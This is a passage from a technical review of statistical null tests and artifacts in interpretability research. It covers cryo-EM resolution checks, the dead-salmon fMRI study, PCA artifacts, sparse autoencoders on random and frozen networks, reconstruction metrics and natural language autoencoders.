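Chen and colleagues added a test that works with any software. They replaced the fine detail in every picture with noise and repeated the whole analysis. Any agreement between the halves at that level of detail must then come from the analysis. If the halves agree with score $F_t$ on the original pictures and $F_n$ on the altered ones, the corrected score is

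$$F_{\text{true}} = \frac{F_t - F_n}{1 - F_n}$$

For example, the correction lowers an apparent agreement of 0.5 to 0.375 if the altered pictures score 0.2. In one analysis of beta-galactosidase, it changed the estimated resolution from 6.3 to 7.0 ångströms. When the researchers kept the halves separate throughout, they found no overfitting.

Neither method can detect an error that both halves share. Chen and colleagues say their test does not show whether a map retains bias from its starting model. Balanov and colleagues showed a similar problem with picking. They split pure noise into two independent halves and took 100,000 patches from each, using either the same template or Topaz, a widely used neural network for finding particles. In both cases, the maps built from the two halves agreed strongly. When the patches were picked at random, the maps showed almost no agreement.

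In 2013, Pawel Penczek warned on the 3DEM mailing list that standard checks could give some users "a false sense of self-confidence". The same caution applies to training a sparse autoencoder twice, because both runs can produce the same artifact from their shared design or data.

### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The scan alternated between photographs and rest, and the researchers tested every voxel for a difference between the two.

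The salmon study counted a voxel as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. It tested 8,064 voxels, so chance alone should produce about eight active ones. It found 16, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Noise in neighbouring voxels is often correlated, so false positives tend to clump, which makes them look more like real activity.

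*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the scan below 5%, each of the 8,064 voxels would need a p-value below about 0.000006 to count as active. Bennett and colleagues tried two standard corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected proportion of false positives among the voxels reported as active. Neither left any active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 25%.

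Strict thresholds can also create a false impression. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) reanalysed scans of people doing an attention task. With the usual correction, a slice through the brain showed one active region, on the right side. When the researchers also displayed weaker results in faded colours, a similar response was visible on the left, so the one-sided pattern was largely a result of hiding everything below the threshold. A circuit diagram that leaves out every connection below a threshold can mislead in the same way.

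### False positives in resting brains

Bennett and colleagues showed what happens when researchers skip the correction. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the corrections in three popular brain-imaging packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, using invented timings. They ran about three million group analyses on random subsets of these people.

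Nobody had performed the task, so any group effect in the results was false. With the software set to a 5% error rate, about 5% of the analyses should have produced a false effect. For some combinations of settings, as many as 70% did.

The problem was mainly with tests of clusters. These tests mark every voxel above a lenient threshold, then check whether any connected group of marked voxels is too large to be due to chance. The result depends on how smooth the noise is, because smoother noise forms larger clusters. The standard formulas assumed that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly at long distances, so chance produced larger clusters than the formulas predicted.

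False positives were most common when the threshold for marking a voxel was 0.01, and much less common at 0.001. Tests of individual voxels generally stayed within the 5% limit. Most permutation tests did too. These tests repeatedly shuffle the labels on the real data to measure how large clusters get by chance. Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results called some 40,000 studies into question, but later published a correction that removed the number. Many of those studies had used settings less prone to error.

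Developers had mostly checked their methods on simulated noise, which could fit the assumptions built into the formulas. The resting scans exposed the problem because they had the irregularities of real data. An interpretability tool could likewise pass a test on simple random numbers and still produce artifacts on real activations.

### Why principal component analysis produces waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises high-dimensional data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two or three components and look for shapes.

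From the late 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation. Their maps showed broad gradients and waves across continents, which they interpreted as traces of ancient migrations. In Europe, they linked a south-east to north-west gradient to the spread of early farmers. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, with no large expansions. PCA still produced gradients and waves much like those on the published maps.

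The waves arise because neighbouring populations are genetically similar. In a row of villages where similarity falls steadily with distance, the pattern that captures the most variation will be broad, high at one end and low at the other. The next pattern has to be perpendicular to the first while remaining as broad as possible, so it is high at both ends and low in the middle. Each further pattern adds another half-wave. The migrations may still have happened, but the waves are weak evidence for them because ordinary local movement would produce the same maps.

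Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case of a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. For a long walk of length $T$ in a space of many dimensions, the position along component $k$ at time $t$, and that component's share of the total variance, are approximately

$$p_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad s_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

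The first component therefore captures about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The walk had no preferred direction, but a researcher who saw these figures might conclude that the path was confined to a few important ones. A plot of the first two components is a smooth arch. The arch is a parabola because the identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ makes the position on the second component a quadratic function of the position on the first.

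Researchers use the same kind of plot to show how a network's weights change during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined three image classifiers, ranging from a linear model to the 50-layer ResNet-50. In each case, the curves and the shares of variance resembled those of a random walk with some drift. The tidy curves were therefore not evidence that the weights followed a simple path, although the networks were learning and their paths were not merely random.

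### What to check when activations form a curve

The same artifact can appear when a researcher runs PCA on activations for inputs that come in an order, such as successive positions in a text, numbers or dates. If neighbouring inputs have similar activations, an arch or a wave is expected. To test for this, the researcher can generate random data whose similarity falls with distance in the same way, and check whether the same analysis produces the same shape. The researcher can also plot later components. If each adds another half-wave and the variance falls roughly as $1/k^2$, smoothness is probably enough to explain the curve. Splitting the inputs into two halves will not show whether the curve is an artifact, because both halves will be smooth.

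A closed circle has a slightly different explanation. Suppose the similarity between the activations for two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, with Sunday next to Monday. The components then come in pairs, each made up of a sine and a cosine that have equal variance and complete a whole number of cycles over the week. If the pair that completes one cycle has the most variance, plotting the leading pair gives a circle with the days in order. The circle is then another way of showing that nearby days have similar activations. This similarity may be a real property of the network, but it could come simply from texts that mention neighbouring days together.

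Showing that the network uses the circle to calculate with days takes more evidence. A researcher could rotate the part of an activation that lies in the circle's plane by a seventh of a turn, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the network's answer moves by one day. Changes of the same size in other directions should not have that effect.

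## Does the tool report less on an untrained network?

Interpretability researchers can run a null test by applying the whole analysis to a network that has learned nothing, usually one with random weights, and comparing the results with those from the trained network. The test is similar to the one in Greenwich, where some of the schoolboys drew canals while copying a disc that had none, so their drawings could not show that canals existed. Anything the analysis finds in the random network must come from the data, the architecture or the tool. If the analysis finds no more in the trained network, its results are not evidence of learning.

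Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the test well known in 2018 with a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect an image classifier's decision. Some methods still produced plausible maps after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover grammatical information from random networks. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which randomise the labels instead of the network. Each word gets an arbitrary label, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on real ones, we can learn little about the network from its accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites findings that circuit discovery and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm can also produce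 explanations of random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

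- the trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so that the same token never looked the same twice

For each SAE they sampled 100 latents and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each one from passages that activated it. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

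In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5, which shows that the scoring procedure does not give high scores to latents with no consistent trigger. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between trained and random versions. The pattern held when the researchers trained on ten times as much text in two models, and when they varied the dictionary size in another.

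The interpretability score also did not reflect the quality of the SAE well. When Heap and colleagues cut the dictionary for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 64 latents per dimension to 2, and the number of latents active at once from 32 to 4, reconstruction became clearly worse but the score barely changed.

Their examples suggest why random networks score so well. One latent from an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, proofreading or vehicle documents. Another, from a model with random weights, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model labeled it as representing people or entities with authority over something, although the token alone explains the examples. Latents that respond to one token are the easiest to describe, so a dictionary full of them will get a high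 average score.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the passages that activate it most. The entropy $H$ is zero for a latent that responds only to "papers" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Some latents in the random models also had high entropy, but their descriptions tended to be poor. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, a difference that the average score did not show.

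Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a more direct measure of abstraction. They calculate how much each position in the text influences a latent, and then how evenly that influence is spread. In pairs of one context-dependent latent and one token-dependent latent, the measure ranked the context-dependent one higher 73–84% of the time. They also found that, among the latents they examined that researchers use to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), most of the effective ones responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. This measure needs a null test too, because attention heads with random weights also mix information from different positions.

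### What a random network preserves

The SAE may be right about the random network. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists their strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths. Text is already sparse in this way, since any particular word is absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve that sparsity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks add sparse structure. When they fed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output with few active latents almost as well as when the input was sparse. They do not say which effect matters more in Pythia.

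The "papers" latent correctly describes the random network's activations, which do differ when the word is "papers". It becomes an artifact when a researcher presents it as something the network learned. The same caution applies to a single-token latent in a trained network, because it may also reflect only the input.

This may explain why earlier tests had a different result. Heap and colleagues report that, in chess models, Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a concept in language is often rare in the text, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be. Bricken and colleagues also found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the larger gap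 in the smallest Pythia model.

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This measure can't be used to compare trained and random networks, because a random network already predicts so badly that the replacement makes no meaningful difference.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

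Researchers can also randomise part of the tool and leave the network alone. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while preventing some components from learning:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, random numbers determine which inputs excite each latent. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
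- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

They used layers 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives averages over three runs at layer 12 of Gemma, for a design called BatchTopK with about 160 latents active at a time:

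| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For probing, the researchers chose the latents that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, and trained a classifier on those latents alone. Guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they used the RAVEL benchmark, where they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. They also scored written descriptions of 200 latents per SAE. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored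 above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current benchmarks can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported, because no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, but the 0.73 against 0.72 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder was also clearly worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.58 against 0.85 when both used another SAE design, JumpReLU. That frozen decoder started from random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which gave it some information about the network. Without that information, it scored 0.46.

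The paper's significance tests also found many differences. Across both models and all three layers, the trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per condition, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE from the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He calculated that two single scores for one-latent probing should differ by at least 0.035 before a researcher treats the difference as real. The soft-frozen decoder's gap of about 0.06 exceeds this threshold, but the frozen decoder's gap of about 0.03 does not. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs and their SAEs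 also varied from one training run to the next.

The editing scores need a different baseline, about 0.5, because each averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. The frozen SAEs matched the trained ones there because the benchmark detected little successful editing by any of them.

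### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the three baselines, but it is also the least random. Let $w$ be a latent's random starting direction and $v$ a direction worth learning, both of length one. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. If $w$ and $v$ are exactly perpendicular, the latent can move to

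$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,v$$

This direction has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. It keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and reaches 0.6 with $v$, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Of the dictionary's 73,728 starting directions, the one nearest to $v$ will usually have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, and a latent that starts there can reach about 0.67. For comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) treats latents from two SAEs as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7.

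Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to align fully with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out full alignment but leaves room for a similarity of 0.6. Their experiment with tighter limits suggests that this room matters. The table adds the largest similarity that a latent could reach with a perpendicular direction:

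| Required similarity to start | Reachable similarity to a new direction | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

All the limited and frozen decoders in this table began with directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Letting them move just far enough to reach 0.31 raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, and raised editing performance from near the do-nothing level to almost that of the trained SAE. The learned movement therefore accounts for much of the soft-frozen decoder's success. The latents may have moved towards the network's own features, but they could also have improved by fitting together better as a set.

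Probing with one latent did not benefit in the same way. The fully frozen decoder scored slightly higher than all three soft-frozen versions and below only the fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some random direction will separate almost any two groups of texts, just as some voxel in a dead salmon will seem to respond to photographs. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's directions mean anything, and this is the conclusion the baseline results support most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and judging the gap on each benchmark separately.

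### Turning the comparison into a statistical test

Comparing a trained network with one random network does not show how much random networks differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes analysing many of them and counting how often they do as well as the trained one. If $T$ is a score such as a probe's accuracy, and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

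$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 5 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 6/101, or about 0.06. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them match.

The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. In both tasks, much of the information is in the words themselves. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that a probe misses when it averages over all the words in a review.

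The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, and a probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was far above the random ones by the final layers. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

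Testing on many random networks is quick for probes, which train in seconds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes much longer to train, and each random network needs a new one. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours on one graphics processor per SAE. At that rate, 20 random networks would take 240 hours for a single layer. Heap and colleagues estimated the variation between random seeds only for their smallest model, using five seeds.

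### Which comparison answers which claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose the null model to suit the claim and report the choice. This table matches its suggestions, and the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, to the claims they can test:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Training put this structure in the network | The same architecture with all weights random |
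| The layers added it to what the embeddings contain | Trained embeddings with random layers |
| One block of the network contributes it | The trained network with only that block randomised |
| It appears late in training | A partly trained copy of the network |
| Individual neurons carry it | The same activations after a random rotation |
| A probe's accuracy is better than chance | The same activations with shuffled labels |
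| An SAE's score depends on the directions it learned | A frozen decoder |
| An SAE's score depends on when it learned to activate latents | A frozen encoder |

A control that doesn't match the claim can make a weak claim look well tested. A sentiment probe on a randomly initialised BERT would beat a shuffled-label control, even though the network has learned nothing. Rotating the activations would not expose a faulty SAE, because its dictionary, rotated the same way, would fit them just as well. Random weights also need a realistic scale. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than the original initialisations did, and suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights.

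Random networks help with only some of the ways an explanation can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for testing many hypotheses.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a short list of directions might if the network stores a concept as a curve.
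- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and concludes that the network computes it.

Null models mainly show where a measurement doesn't match the claim it is used to support. In the Pythia study, the interpretability score measured how well a description predicts a latent's activations, not whether the network learned the feature. Repeated runs and standard corrections address estimation error, while misspecification shows up as error that remains in the best available explanation.

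The paper therefore asks researchers to report more than a comparison with random networks. They should state which behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow, how they measure error, and whether their claim is about description, prediction or cause. They should also report the remaining error, the variation across seeds and datasets, and any rival explanations that fit as well as their own. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses and does not test them.

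A small example in the paper shows why passing a null test doesn't rule out non-identifiability. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off B leaves the output unchanged, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. Switching off A also leaves it unchanged, so B alone does too. Both explanations would easily beat a random network, but the correct one includes both components. A researcher can show this by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes to 1 even though B is still 0, so B alone can't be the explanation. The same test on B rules out A alone. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which components to set.

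## What does good reconstruction prove?

Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs beat partly frozen ones more consistently on explained variance than on any other benchmark. Explained variance measures reconstruction, which SAEs are trained directly to improve, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Whether it is also evidence that the SAE found the network's own structure depends on what the measure counts and what else could have produced the same score.

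### Measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the squared error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, which is the reconstruction term in the SAE loss. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so researchers usually report explained variance instead. It compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation, $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

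A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction no better than the average scores 0.

Other measures concern the model's predictions once the reconstruction has replaced the activation. One is the increase in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before the replacement, $P$, with those after it, $Q$:

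$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, "Lyon" 30% and "Nice" 10%, and the replacement swaps the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Nice". If the next word is "Paris", the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.22.

A reconstruction with a small squared error can also change the model's behaviour, while one with a larger error can preserve it. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the later layers use only the sign of the second number. For the activation (10, 1), the reconstruction (10, −1) captures 96% of the squared length but reverses the model's answer. The reconstruction (5, 1) captures 75% and leaves the answer unchanged.

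### How a score of 99.96% can hide a large error

Something similar happens in real language models. Many of them produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

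If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

If the main direction holds a fraction $w$ of the total variance, an SAE that rebuilt that direction perfectly and nothing else would leave $1-w$ of the total unexplained. With $w$ at 0.99, it would explain 99% of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. The unexplained fraction in those directions was about 890 times the unexplained fraction of the total.

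The main direction is a real part of the network, and the model depends on it, so the 99.96% is calculated correctly. But the figure provides very little information about the directions that distinguish one text from another.

How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the main direction is typically only 2–5% larger than the total unexplained fraction. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about 2.1 times as large. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times as large when the evaluation includes the most extreme activations, which the developers left out of training. Leaving out roughly 0.8% of activations brings that ratio close to 1.

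Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the main direction before training an SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. They also tried whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary about equally in every direction. In Qwen, whitening cut the error outside the main direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. A researcher who compared only total error would have rejected the whitened SAE, even though it captured more of the differences between texts.

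### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions worse. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the size of the error explained the damage, using GPT-2 small and a public set of SAEs. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction, picked a random point at the same distance from the activation, and compared how much the two replacements changed the next-token predictions. If only the size of the error mattered, the two effects would match.

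Measured by KL divergence over two million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. The gap was not due to reconstructions being shorter than the originals, and it remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position instead of throughout the text. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

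The comparison favors the random point, though. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions and vary much more in some directions than in others. If the later layers responded strongly to only 100 of those dimensions, a random error would put about 13% of its squared length there, and the rest would have little effect. An SAE's errors are the parts of real activations that it failed to reconstruct, so they lie more in the directions where activations vary.

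To match the uneven spread of real activations, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with purely random directions, but errors in the better-matched directions generally did about as much damage as the SAE reconstructions. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but results varied at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not say why. Eklund and colleagues had exposed a similar weakness in how developers tested brain-imaging packages.

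The reply removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are peculiar, but the errors still harm the model more than a little random noise would.

Researchers can avoid this by training an SAE end-to-end, which means training it to keep the KL divergence low. These SAEs have a large squared error but change the predictions little, the reverse of the usual mismatch. Lee and Heimersheim exaggerated the SAEs' errors by pushing activations further and further in the direction of the error. The predictions barely changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. (Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) Pushing activations along the latents of the purely end-to-end SAEs also changed the output less than pushing them along the latents of ordinary SAEs. They suspect that end-to-end training exploits parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. If they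 are right, a low KL divergence can also come from a code that the network doesn't use.

### What SAEs leave out

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) reconstructed activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, then used linear regression to predict each reconstruction error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the regression explained 86–95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 30–72% of the variation in the error vector itself. If the errors had been random noise, the regression would have explained almost nothing.

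Features missing from the dictionary would make errors predictable in this way. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. A feature adds $s_i^2$ to the squared error when it is on and nothing when it is off, so its contribution is always $s_i$ times its current strength. A regression can recover each feature's current strength from the activation, so it can compute the squared error exactly. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, which would make the prediction good but not perfect.

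Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i>m} a_i f_i \;+\; \text{dense part} \;+\; \text{introduced error}$$

The sum covers the features that don't fit in a dictionary of $m$ latents. The dense part is anything that a few directions can't express, such as noise or a concept stored as a complicated curve. The introduced error is an artifact that the SAE creates when it gives a latent the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

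Nobody can observe the three parts separately. Engels and colleagues argue that the part of the error that the regression cannot predict is mostly introduced error. They found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part and left the rest about the same size. This suggests that larger SAEs alone will not bring the error to zero.

Two further experiments support the distinction between the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part left about 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so omitting the unpredictable part also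 harms the model's performance.

A slower, more careful way of choosing the latent strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. This fits the account less well, because the unpredictable part should have shrunk if poorly chosen strengths were the main cause of the introduced error. The cause may instead be the dictionary directions or the limit on active latents, or some of the dense part may be unpredictable too. Engels and colleagues say the size of each component is still uncertain.

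Later work shows that part of the error depends on the text an SAE has to cover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain and compared them with Gemma Scope on two Gemma models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed the models' predictions less. An SAE with fewer subjects to cover can therefore represent some of what a general SAE leaves out.

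Researchers often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", but they use the term for several different quantities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that some figures are shares of activation variance, some of weighted paths through a circuit diagram, and others of prompts that a judge considered explained. These have different denominators, so a 30% remainder in one study can't be compared with a 30% remainder in another.

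### Descriptions in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a passage of ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Both train to reduce the same error:

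$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation scaled to length one, $z$ is the description, $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first train on examples. To make these examples, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed another model, Claude Opus 4.5, snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Training on these guesses gave an explained variance of about 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to 0.6–0.8.

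The loss does not measure whether a description is true. Suppose a network has only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cooking. If the verbaliser writes "cooking" for the first and "dogs" for the second, the reconstructor can learn to turn "cooking" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1). The reconstruction is then perfect even though every description is false. A verbaliser and reconstructor that used the correct labels would have the same loss, so further training would not correct the mistake.

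Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in general terms, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. An NLA's starting point makes its descriptions more likely to be true. Both copies of the model already use English words with their ordinary meanings, they begin with descriptions that Claude wrote from the real text, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from that start.

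### Anthropic's evidence for its descriptions

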